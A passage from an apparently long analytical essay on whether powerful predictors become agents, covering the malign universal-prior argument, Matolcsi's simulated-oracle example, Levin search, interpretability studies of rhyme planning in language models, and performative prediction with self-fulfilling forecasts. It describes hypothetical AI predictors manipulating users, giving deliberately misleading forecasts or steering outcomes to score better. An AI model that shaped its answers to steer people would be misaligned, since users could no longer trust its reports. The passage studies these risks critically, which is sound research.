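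A more serious difficulty is that the agents can't see the output tape, and nothing in their simulated world has to reveal which events the Turing machine records on it. Critics conclude that the agents could only guess, and would do no better than chance. Defenders of the argument answer that the agents could send the same message in many ways at once, such as through enormous structures or unusually energetic events. A faithful program, by contrast, has to find one particular camera on one particular planet, and nobody built that camera to be easy to find. Both arguments have some merit, but which program is shorter depends on numbers that nobody has calculated.

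The agents would also need a reason to simulate other universes, since this would use computing power they could put to other uses, and agents with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu responds that some universes would have computing power to spare, and that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one civilisation might dominate any given decision. If a hundred civilisations were equally strong, each could act with a probability of 1% and leave the other cases to its rivals. These replies show that the attack is possible, but only if the agents have rather particular interests.

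M's convergence guarantee seems to rule out lasting control by agents. Suppose the agents' program is 3 bits shorter than a faithful program, and both fit all the data so far. The agents' program then has 8/9 of the weight. If the next bit is going to be a 1 and their program prints a 0, the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 1/9. But once the 1 arrives, their program has no weight left. A reviewer of Xu's post argues for this reason that enough data would remove malign agents from any world that a program could generate.

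Nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and one false forecast at the right moment may be all the agents want. A commenter on the review replied that some decisions never produce the data that would expose a lie. If a forecast persuades a government not to build a dam, nobody finds out whether the dam would have held. The guarantee also fails when the data depend on the forecasts. The guarantee is useful because it limits how often agents can mislead the user, but it doesn't limit the damage they can do.

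### How much weight would they have?

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), a post by a former sceptic, considers a comparison by Wei Dai that avoids the Game of Life. Suppose the user's universe and the agents' universe have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. The agents build copies of the user's planet and intervene in them at crucial moments. The two programs then have these parts:

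| Part of the program | Faithful program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | The same laws | The same laws |
| Starting conditions | Those of the user's universe | Those of the agents' universe |
| Location | The user's planet | One of the copies |

If the last two parts take about as many bits for a copy as for the real planet, the two have about equal weight. Wei Dai concludes that a trillion copies would far outweigh the real planet. That conclusion depends on each copy being as easy to locate as the original. If it takes an extra 40 bits to specify one of the trillion copies, each copy has about a trillionth of the real planet's weight, and all of them together have only about the same weight as the real planet.

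The post identifies a more convincing advantage for the agents' program, which comes from how M treats location. M does not assume that its data come from somebody's computer rather than, say, the inside of a star, so a faithful program has to use bits to specify that they come from a planet with life and from a sensor that someone attached to a predictor. The agents' program doesn't have to specify much of this, because agents who want to influence decisions would only copy decision-makers. The post leaves open whether specifying the agents' universe takes more bits than this saves.

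According to the post, the argument also requires the agents' universe to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly early and provide a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about other universes, and the user's universe has to be computable. Even then, the agents' influence should fade. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, can have a description shorter than 20 bits, so moments that a short description can single out for an intervention become rare as time goes on. The post describes no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but its guess is that M is probably not malign in practice.

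Another reviewer of Xu's post thinks the danger extends well beyond M, to any powerful system that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses describe its own observations rather than the world as a whole. The reviewer favours a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the physical world and get no complexity penalty for locating the observer. A commenter agreed that this would remove one of the agents' advantages, but not the one they get from concentrating on important decisions.

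### A version without the universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without most of this machinery. In his thought experiment, humanity must either fight some aliens or give in to their demands. It asks an honest, superintelligent oracle how likely the president is, under each choice, to approve of the decision ten years later. The oracle reasons that simulating such a moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators probably share the aliens' values and will reward advice to give in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

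To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the real world the president would approve of war with probability 0.8 and of giving in with probability 0.3. In a simulation, the simulators make sure that war always meets with disapproval and giving in always meets with approval. If the oracle thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a simulation, it forecasts approval with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for war and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93 for giving in.

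Matolcsi's main diagnosis is that humanity asked only for a forecast, when a good decision also depends on the stakes. A decision in the real world may affect whole planets, while one in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. If the real case matters a million times as much, war scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 80,000 and giving in scores about 30,000, which reverses the advice without changing the probabilities.

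This view helps clarify the problem, but it doesn't make it easy for users of M to solve. M outputs only the total, 0.93, not how much of it came from simulations. To weight the two cases differently, the user would have to examine the programs in the mixture and decide which ones describe a simulation.

Matolcsi's oracle differs from M in that it reasons about simulators and reaches a conclusion, while M only adds up the weights of programs. If agents gain control of M's output, the selection happens in their universe.

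### Penalising long programs more heavily

A stronger preference for short programs might suppress agents' programs if they are longer than faithful ones. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* examines this idea for a predictor that assesses the risks of other systems' plans. The paper assumes that an agent's program consists of a faithful model of the world plus a goal, and that the goal adds only about 1 bit. It proposes dividing a program's weight by 4, 8 or more for every extra bit, instead of by 2.

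This does reduce the agents' share, but it distorts other forecasts too. Suppose one program says that a plan is safe, and four different programs, each 2 bits longer, say that it is dangerous. Under the usual weights, the four together exactly balance the one:

| Each extra bit divides the weight by | Share of an agent's program that is 1 bit longer than its rival | Forecast that the plan is dangerous |
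|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 1/17 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in a million | About 4 in a trillion |

The plan is the same in every row. The heavier penalty only makes the predictor give less weight to the programs that produced the warning, which is a bad property in a system meant to give warnings. It also slows learning. If the right program is 100 bits longer than a wrong one, the data normally have to favour it by 100 bits before the two have equal weight. With a factor of 4, the data have to favour it by 200 bits.

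Randomness causes a further problem. Under the usual weights, a program that copies n coin tosses from its tape splits its weight among 2^n possible outputs without losing any. If every toss counts as part of the program and each bit divides the weight by 4, only 2^(-n) of the weight remains. After 20 tosses, the hypothesis of a fair coin keeps only about a millionth of its weight, for no good reason. We could leave the tosses out of the count, but then the forecasts would depend on where we draw the line between program and randomness, which doesn't matter under the usual weights.

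The proposal also relies on the agents' program being longer than the faithful one, which the malign prior argument disputes. If the agents' program is 1 bit shorter, the proposal would make the problem worse, raising that program's share from 2/3 to 4/5 with a factor of 4, and to 8/9 with a factor of 8.

Xu mentions two other defences. One is to choose the universal machine using precise details of history, so that agents elsewhere can't predict which version of M they need to influence. This works only if they can't simulate our history in enough detail. The other is to penalise slow programs. This should count heavily against a program that waits for intelligent life to evolve before it prints anything useful, but a fast program might still contain fast agents.

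Even people who take the argument seriously doubt that it matters much for systems we could build. Matolcsi expects more ordinary problems with oracles to come first. A commenter on Xu's post points out that the computing power a predictor uses to run a hypothesis much smarter than its user would be better used to make the user's own system smarter. Another replies that the predictor could adjust its forecasts by reasoning about what the agents would probably do, as Xu and Christiano did, without simulating them.

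## Does prediction with limited computing power require planning?

M sums over every program, so it never has to choose what to compute. A real predictor needs some way to divide its limited time among programs. If it did this by estimating what each computation would achieve, it would contain a planner, even though Bayes' rule involves no planning.

Some methods can learn almost any pattern on a finite computer without planning. Powerful prediction therefore does not strictly require planning, although some people conclude that it does.

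### Running every program on a timetable

Leonid Levin described the best-known of these methods in 1973. Levin search looks for solutions to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each L-bit program a fraction 2^(-L) of the time, and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check.

On the toy machine, 0000... would get a quarter of the steps, and 0101... and 0011... would get an eighth each. The other half would go, forever, to the tapes that print nothing, because Levin search never checks whether those steps would be more useful elsewhere.

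If a program of L bits can solve the problem in T steps, Levin search solves it in about 2^L × T steps. This is a good guarantee in theory, because the slowdown depends only on the program and not on how large the problem is. In practice the slowdown is usually hopeless. The last column below assumes a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers:

| Length of the program | Slowdown | Time to run one step of the program |
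|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10^9 | A billionth of a second |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | About a second |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | About 40,000 years |

A similar timetable works for prediction. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) describes a predictor that sees n bits and then runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the data and continues for at least one more bit, and predicts the next bit printed by the shortest of them.

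This predictor eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that some program can print with the nth bit appearing in fewer than 2^n steps. That includes practically every sequence anyone could ever compute. The predictor is a very short program and doesn't plan. But after only 100 bits of data, its schedule would allow about 6 × 10^60 steps, so nobody could use it.

### Do powerful predictors have to be complex?

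Legg's better-known result seems to support the opposite conclusion. He defines a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He proves that any computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof uses Putnam's construction and keeps track of program lengths. Suppose a predictor is 500 bits long. A program that runs this predictor and prints the opposite of each forecast needs only a few more bits, perhaps 520 in total. The predictor gets every bit of that sequence wrong, so it can't learn all sequences of complexity up to 520 bits. A predictor that could learn all sequences of complexity up to 10,000 bits would therefore have to be roughly 10,000 bits long. M has a short definition, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because M is incomputable.

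The short predictor with the timetable doesn't contradict this, because it fails on sequences that take too long to compute. Legg shows that the difficulty comes entirely from these slow sequences.

A predictor that needs thousands of bits of complexity isn't necessarily doing anything sophisticated, such as planning, as Legg's own construction shows. He builds a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n and is only slightly longer than n bits. It consists of a short, fixed piece of code and one enormous number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever.

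The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough, then looks among those for one that matches the data. On the toy machine with n = 3, h is 3, so the predictor stops waiting after three programs because no others will ever print enough. Nearly all its complexity is in h, which only determines when to stop waiting. A program that plays perfect chess by brute-force search compares moves by their results, yet it is very short. Complexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a system compares options by their results.

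Legg also proves that, for large enough n, no consistent system of mathematics can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. He estimates that this limit is around n = 1,000, and concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The designers of such predictors may therefore not understand how they work, though this doesn't make the predictors agents.

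### Saving time by learning

A useful predictor has to avoid most of the 2^L slowdown. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) shows that learning can do this. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a predictor can improve its language with experience. If many successful programs contain the same routine, the predictor can give that routine a short name. When this makes the right program 30 bits shorter, the search finds it about a billion times faster.

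They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information past data contain about the solution, measured as the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. If running time doesn't matter, a system can solve every problem of this kind by brute force and doesn't need to learn. The complexity of whatever generates the problems also limits the speed-up. If the universal prior itself generated them, past problems would not help the system solve new ones.

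Prediction with limited computing power doesn't require planning. A search for predictive programs can follow a fixed timetable that gives more time to programs resembling past successes. A basic language model performs the same series of operations for every token, however hard the token is to predict. Training has already determined what to compute, so prediction doesn't require planning the computation.

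Planning becomes more attractive when a system can't run every program at once. Suppose it picks one program at random, according to the programs' weights, and runs it to the end before trying another. Achille and Soatto show that the average running time is infinite, even if the system avoids programs that never stop. A program with weight w that runs for 1/w steps adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many such programs. To keep the average finite, the system has to estimate how long each program will take and favour the quick ones.

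A predictor with limited computing power may also have to decide when further computation would help too little to justify the time. For example, suppose a compressor can test two ideas for shortening a file but can use only one. Idea A is equally likely to save 10 kilobytes or nothing. Idea B always saves 6. The user would give up 1 kilobyte of savings to avoid the computing time needed to test either idea.

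| What the compressor does | Expected saving after costs |
|---|---|
| Tests A only | 4 |
| Tests B only | 5 |
| Tests both | 6 |
| Tests A, then B only if A fails | 6.5 |

Economists call this a Pandora's box problem, and Achille and Soatto use it to describe a system that can forecast the benefits of more searching. A compressor that worked out the last row for itself would be doing agent-like computation. But a programmer who knew these figures could write "test A, then B if A fails" into the code, and the compressor would get the same 6.5 without planning. Planning is useful when nobody can work out a good rule beforehand.

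### Treating model-building as action

Ruffini (2026) proposes building this kind of planning into every powerful predictor. In *The Agentic Compressor*, which he wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, he argues that a system should choose how to improve its model of the data. It could, for example, simulate a hypothesis, compare two hypotheses, revise one part of the model, or merge two parts. It would score each option by how much it shortens the model and the data together, minus a penalty for the computation used.

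Ruffini's main example is a physicist, who asks which hypothesis is worth testing and which approximation is probably wrong instead of applying the same procedure to every piece of data. He proposes giving an AI system two planners, one to choose actions in the world and another to choose operations on the model. He says nobody has built the full version yet, and he reports no experiments.

The physicist is a good example of how people save effort, but Ruffini's claim that any powerful modelling system "must" work this way is too strong. Levin search is a counterexample if we ignore speed. One of the programs it runs would be his proposed agentic compressor. If that program is L bits long, Levin search is slower than it by a factor of at most about 2^L. The planning would take place inside that program, while the search running it would still follow a fixed schedule.

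Planning also uses computing time. To decide whether to run a simulation, the inner planner has to estimate the simulation's benefit, and that estimate might take more time than it is worth. A second planner could decide which estimates to make, but its decisions would take time too, so at some level the system has to follow a fixed rule. How much planning is useful on top of that rule probably varies from task to task.

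*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues more broadly that AI agents will outcompete AI tools that only advise people, partly because agents will be better at prediction itself. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to us. A system can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, what design to use and what new data to collect. Gwern regards all these choices as actions and argues that methods for learning to act will improve them.

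A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labeled "low" or "high", and a system has to find the dividing line to within 0.001. It needs on the order of a thousand labels if the numbers are random, but only ten if it can choose them. It does this by getting the label for the middle of the remaining range each time, which halves the range.

This example also shows a weakness in the argument. "Ask about the middle" is a fixed rule that responds to the answers but never compares one question with another. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer give more weight to some parts of its input, similarly calculates those weights by a formula, without working out what would happen under different ones. Gwern and Ruffini both count attention as a kind of action, although Ruffini acknowledges that no separate planner selects it. If that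 is enough for action, the term is too broad to help much in deciding whether something is an agent.

Gwern also argues that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. As Gwern notes, this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Even with that assumption, the argument shows only that agents can match other predictors, not that a good predictor has to be an agent. Gwern's examples include AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. But self-play trained it to win, so its success is little evidence that acting makes a system better at predicting people.

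### Agents contain predictors

Stronger mathematical results support the converse, that agency requires prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve many different goals, including long series of sub-goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. A competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows which goal that is. Repeating this with different pairs of goals gives an estimate of the probability of each result of each action. If an agent is perfect at goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the estimate for an event of probability 1/2 is off by at most 0.1, and with up to 5,001 sub-goals, by at most 0.01.

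They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

We need to show that predictive models contain agents, but this theorem, like Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents, shows only the converse. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

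### Planning inside language models

Experiments can test whether prediction leads to planning in practice. Language models are natural subjects because nobody programs them to plan and their basic training consists of predicting the next token.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". The model could have selected "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, or it could have done so at the start of the line.

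A single neuron in such a network often has many unrelated roles, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea. They traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

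When they suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed as well. Adding features for "green" could make the line end in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word whose features they had added 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

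This is good evidence that the later word influenced the earlier ones. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also not a pure predictor, because Anthropic trained it further to act as an assistant.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that outsiders can't reproduce a study of a private model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained only to predict text. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between lines with different rhymes, then added that difference while the model was writing. In one case, the first line ended in "wing" and the model's second line ended "where true joy will sing". When they steered the model towards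 rhymes with "light", its second line ended "bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the last word and hid the first line. When the models filled in the missing word, they produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must already have been leading towards it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even small ones.

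Other researchers define planning more strictly and find less of it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) look for an internal feature that points to a particular later word. They count this as planning only if suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word between it and the later word, and stops the later word from appearing. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test, and the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word.

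The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which required a "1" near the end of the line. A feature for this "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was predicting a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the code failed. The version without assistant training also planned, but less effectively, which suggests that training on prediction alone can produce some planning.

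A model's activity can contain information about a later word that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although they used only five pairs of prompts and the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models, which instead took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when generating the rhyming word.

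*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports similarly mixed results. Some models write "an" instead of "a" because a word such as "accountant" is coming, but even large models seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets. The studies' conclusions differ partly because they define planning differently. There is little doubt that some language models take account of later words, but good predictors don't all seem to have to do this in the same way.

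We should also expect an accurate forecaster to take account of later words. Suppose 60% of suitable second lines end in "rabbit" and 40% in "habit", and the word "like" appears at a certain point in 70% of the "rabbit" lines and 10% of the "habit" lines. The correct probability for "like" at that point is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. One way to calculate this is to forecast the ending first. If we then removed "rabbit" as a possible ending, the probability of "like" would fall to 0.1, much as the wording changed in Anthropic's experiment.

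If the model then writes "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.42/0.46, or about 91%. The system would seem to be steering the line towards "rabbit", even though it had only forecast words and picked them at random according to their forecast probabilities. To show that a model selects words because they lead to a rhyme, researchers would need evidence that it picks those words more often than an accurate forecast would predict. The rhyme experiments show that the models look ahead, but not that they prefer one ending to another.

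### Does choosing computations involve wants?

The compressor that works out the best order for its two tests does want something in the sense used here, because it selects tests to get a smaller file with less computing time. But this want is very limited. Even if someone had bet their house on tomorrow's weather, the compressor would still run test A first, because its scores depend only on file size and computing time.

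How far the planner's goals extend depends on its options and how it scores them. If it can only choose the order of its tests, it has no basis for preferring one state of the outside world to another. If it can also rent more computers, and predicts that doing so would let it shorten the file further, it might act in the outside world to improve compression. If it could also edit the file, replacing everything with zeros would give the best compression.

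A designer can rule out the second problem by scoring each option on how well it compresses the original file, so that editing the file doesn't improve the score. Renting computers is harder to rule out by scoring, because it would help compress the original file. The simplest protection is to leave renting off the list of options. Readers replying to Gwern's essay made the related point that a system that picks its own training examples is still very far from one that acts freely in the world.

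Gwern denies that there is a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and describes many layers that a system might learn to control. This is true across the range of systems people could build, but any particular system has access to only some of those layers. If a planner can choose only among its own calculations, we have no reason to expect it to have goals about anything else, unless training has produced goals that go beyond those choices.

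## Does a predictor whose forecasts affect the world steer it?

A predictor that plans nothing can still change the world through the people who act on its forecasts. Its forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can make customers withdraw their money. In that case the predictor has influenced the bank, but it has steered the bank only if it chose the forecast to affect what the customers would do.

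### The argument from 2012

Muehlhauser gave the best-known argument that a powerful predictor would steer the world. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, he based it on an old draft by Daniel Dewey. The argument starts with a predictor that has an enormous record of the real world. The programs that fit this record best will simulate the world in detail, including the predictor itself and the people who consult it.

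Suppose someone asks for the probability that the bank fails. In the simulated world, someone asks the simulated predictor the same question, and customers react to its answer. Whether the simulated bank fails therefore depends on that answer, which is the number the real predictor has to compute. Muehlhauser concluded that the predictor "selects" forecasts that make themselves accurate. On this view, it has an "implicit goal" that the world should match its predictions, and nothing makes that goal agree with human values.

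A contributor to an online forum had made the core of this argument in April 2011, in reply to a claim that a box printing M's forecasts would never manipulate anyone. If a forecaster has a good rule for working out each day's figure from earlier ones, the rule begins to fail once people act on its forecasts, because each figure now depends on the forecast too. The forecaster then needs a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still correct after people have heard it. The contributor warned that such a forecast could be very different from one nobody hears. For example, a list of tomorrow's likely killers might get longer if the police used it to decide whose doors to break down.

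Some readers of the 2012 version doubted that the predictor could model itself at all. If it would answer A, it should predict B, so it should answer B, which leads it to predict C, and so on without end. Others pointed out that there might be no fixed point (a forecast that is still correct after it is announced), or many. For example, every forecast is wrong if people make an event certain whenever its announced probability is below 1/2 and impossible otherwise, while every forecast is right if the event's chance always equals the announced number.

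Another objection was that a predictor might model its own influence but have no way to use it, since nothing in it searches over possible outputs. A designer could also program it to print "LOOPY" whenever the right answer depends too much on what it announces. Muehlhauser's argument shows that such a predictor faces an equation with its own forecast on both sides, but not how the predictor solves it.

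### Fixed points and high scores

Suppose a town plans a festival, and volunteers turn up only if they expect it to go ahead. If a forecaster announces probability q, the festival's true chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8q. The forecast matches the true chance only when q = 0.1 + 0.8q, so the only fixed point is q = 0.5.

We can score the forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is log loss with the sign reversed and in a different unit, so scores closer to zero are better. Announcing 0.5 gives an expected score of -0.693.

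A score maximiser would announce about 0.96. The festival's true chance would then be about 0.87, and the expected score would rise to about -0.46. The announcement is too confident by nine percentage points, but the score still improves because the outcome has become much more predictable. Announcing 0.04 would work just as well, because the festival would then almost certainly not happen, and a predictable outcome raises the score whether or not the festival happens.

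The gap between the two procedures depends on how the world responds:

| True chance after announcing q | Fixed point | Its expected score | Score maximiser announces | True chance then | Its expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, whatever q is | 0.40 | -0.673 | 0.40 | 0.40 | -0.673 |
| 0.2 + 0.4q | 0.33 | -0.637 | 0.18 | 0.27 | -0.611 |
| 0.1 + 0.8q | 0.50 | -0.693 | 0.96 or 0.04 | 0.87 or 0.13 | -0.460 |

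In the first row, the announcement changes nothing and the procedures agree. In the other two, only the score maximiser chooses its announcement for its effects. Solving the equation for a fixed point doesn't require comparing the scores of different announcements. In the last row, the fixed point, 0.5, scores worse than every nearby announcement.

So Muehlhauser's conclusion holds for a score maximiser, but it doesn't follow just from a forecast taking account of its own effects.

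### Several correct forecasts

If small changes in a forecast cause only small changes in the event's chance, there is at least one fixed point, but there may be several, and accuracy alone can't decide between them. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted system that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. We would like it to choose the better outcome for humanity, but then somebody has to specify what is better, which people had hoped to avoid by building only a predictor.

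A fixed-point finder doesn't necessarily choose the most predictable outcome. An example adapted from one forum contributor shows this. Suppose sponsors fund the festival only if the forecaster puts its chance above 0.3. If funded, it goes ahead with probability 0.9; otherwise it never happens. Both 0 and 0.9 are fixed points. Announcing 0 has a perfect expected score of 0, while announcing 0.9 has an expected score of -0.325, so a score maximiser would announce 0 and the town would lose its festival.

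The contributor's procedure starts by outputting "above 0.3" at random half the time, and simulates a million towns. The festival goes ahead in about 45% of them. Since 45% is above 0.3, the procedure moves 1% of the way towards always outputting "above 0.3". After about 10,000 rounds it almost always does, and the festival's chance of going ahead is close to 0.9, which is the fixed point with the worse score. If the procedure had started by outputting "above 0.3" less than a third of the time, the chance would have ended at 0 instead.

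This is a good counterexample to the claim that every predictor that finds fixed points must prefer a predictable world. It also shows that the starting point can determine whether the festival happens. In reply, another contributor conjectured that trained models would tend to find fixed points that are easy to compute, but offered no experiments.

### Can a better scoring rule prevent steering?

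A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Log loss and squared error are both proper. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson studied forecasts that do affect the outcome. They showed that the announcement with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the true probability once it's announced. In their simulations, the best-scoring announcement often differed from the true probability by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

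This happens because the penalty for a small inaccuracy is very small. Near a fixed point, the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the event's predictability usually changes in proportion to the error. A slight misstatement therefore improves the expected score. The fixed point at 0.5 is an exception, because predictability hardly changes close to 0.5. There, a small misstatement improves the score only if the true chance moves by more than half as much as the announcement, as it does in the festival example, where it moves by 0.8 times as much.

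For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and his co-authors proved that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best announcement as close to a fixed point as we like, if the forecast's influence is limited. One such rule gives a score of e^(Kq) × (1 - q + 1/K) if the event happens and e^(Kq) × (1/K - q) if it doesn't, where q is the announced probability and K is a large number. If the true chance is 0.1 + 0.8q, the fixed point is 0.5 and the best announcement is 0.5 + 4/K, which is 0.54 when K is 100 and 0.504 when K is 1,000.

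But with K at 100, the rule penalises a small error about 2 × 10^17 times as much when the true probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.1, so it provides almost no incentive to be accurate about unlikely events. Oesterheld and his co-authors also proved that no scoring rule achieves the same result when there are more than two possible outcomes. Most real questions have more than two, so scoring rules alone look like a poor defence against a score maximiser.

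### Retraining on the results

Instead of changing the score, we can fit the forecaster to the data that its last forecast produced, without accounting for how the next forecast will change them. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt analysed this process in "Performative Prediction" (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

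"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two kinds of success. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. In the festival example, 0.5 is stable and 0.96 is optimal, so finding a fixed point is different from maximising a score.

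Repeated retraining takes the forecaster towards the stable answer. If it first announces 0.9, the festival's true chance is 0.82. It then announces 0.82, which makes the chance 0.756, and so on. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. Perdomo and his co-authors prove that retraining converges like this when the world's response is weak enough compared with how sharply the loss penalises errors. With a stronger response, retraining may never settle. If announcing q makes the true chance 1 - q, a forecaster that starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 would be correct.

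Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in 2021 that stable models can be far from optimal, and gave conditions under which a forecaster can search efficiently for an optimal model. In 2022, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced a measure of how much a firm's algorithm can change the people who use it. A firm with little of this power can do no better than fit its current data, but a powerful firm gains by pushing people towards more profitable behaviour. The theory applies to predictors already in use, but the steering comes from a firm or an algorithm that takes its own effects into account when it optimises.

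### Drifting into a fixed point

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about people who build a general-purpose predictor and argue over whether it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. One idea in the story is that the predictor's internal parts might behave like traders in a prediction market, who can profit by making their own bets come true. Training might not produce such parts, but the discussion after the story included some routes to a fixed point that don't need them.

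In one example, a person often asks the predictor what they will do next and tends to follow the answer, which makes them slightly easier to predict. The predictor then learns this pattern, and the person's habits become even more regular, though nobody intended that.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up by another writer, explains how a predictor could reach a fixed point even if it ran out of computing power while simulating itself. Suppose it underestimates its computing power and so simulates a weaker copy, which simulates a still weaker one, until one of the simulated predictors crashes. The predictor one level up then makes its forecast for a world in which nobody hears a forecast, and might give the festival a 0.9 chance. The next one up makes its forecast for a world in which people have heard 0.9, and gives 0.82. After ten more levels, the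 forecast is about 0.53. Cutting off the infinite regress can therefore lead the predictor to a fixed point.

Repeated questions can have the same effect. If the operators keep asking the predictor about the festival and feeding it people's reactions to its last answer, it will go through the same steps as the retrained forecaster. Two predictors that have no information about themselves could go through these steps together if each received the other's forecasts.

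Which fixed point the forecasts reach can also depend on chance. Suppose the festival takes place each year with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces, and the forecaster calculates that probability by dividing the number of past festivals plus one by the number of past years plus two. Its forecasts will settle on some number, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The results of the first few years largely determine how often the festival takes place later, even though the forecaster only counts past festivals and years.

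A more worrying route begins when a predictor treats another predictor as always right. Suppose the other predictor must announce either "the festival will happen", which comes true 90% of the time if announced, or "it won't", which comes true 60% of the time if announced. The first predictor initially gives each announcement a probability of 0.5, then rules out every future in which the forecast is wrong. This leaves 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first announcement and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the second, so the first is now 0.45 / 0.75 = 60% likely.

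If the predictor is really forecasting its own announcement, and then announces whichever is more likely, it will pick the more self-fulfilling one. This is closer to steering than solving for a fixed point is, because announcements gain weight from their results. The follow-up post suggests that some search methods would behave similarly by discarding simulated futures in which a forecast fails. But the effect depends on a false belief that the other predictor is right whatever it announces, and a predictor with enough data on past failures would give up that belief.

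### Forecasts for a world that doesn't hear them

If the trouble comes from people reading a forecast, we could ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read it. Stuart Armstrong proposed this design, called a counterfactual oracle, to remove an AI system's motive to manipulate users through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expected most AI systems that only answer questions to have this motive.

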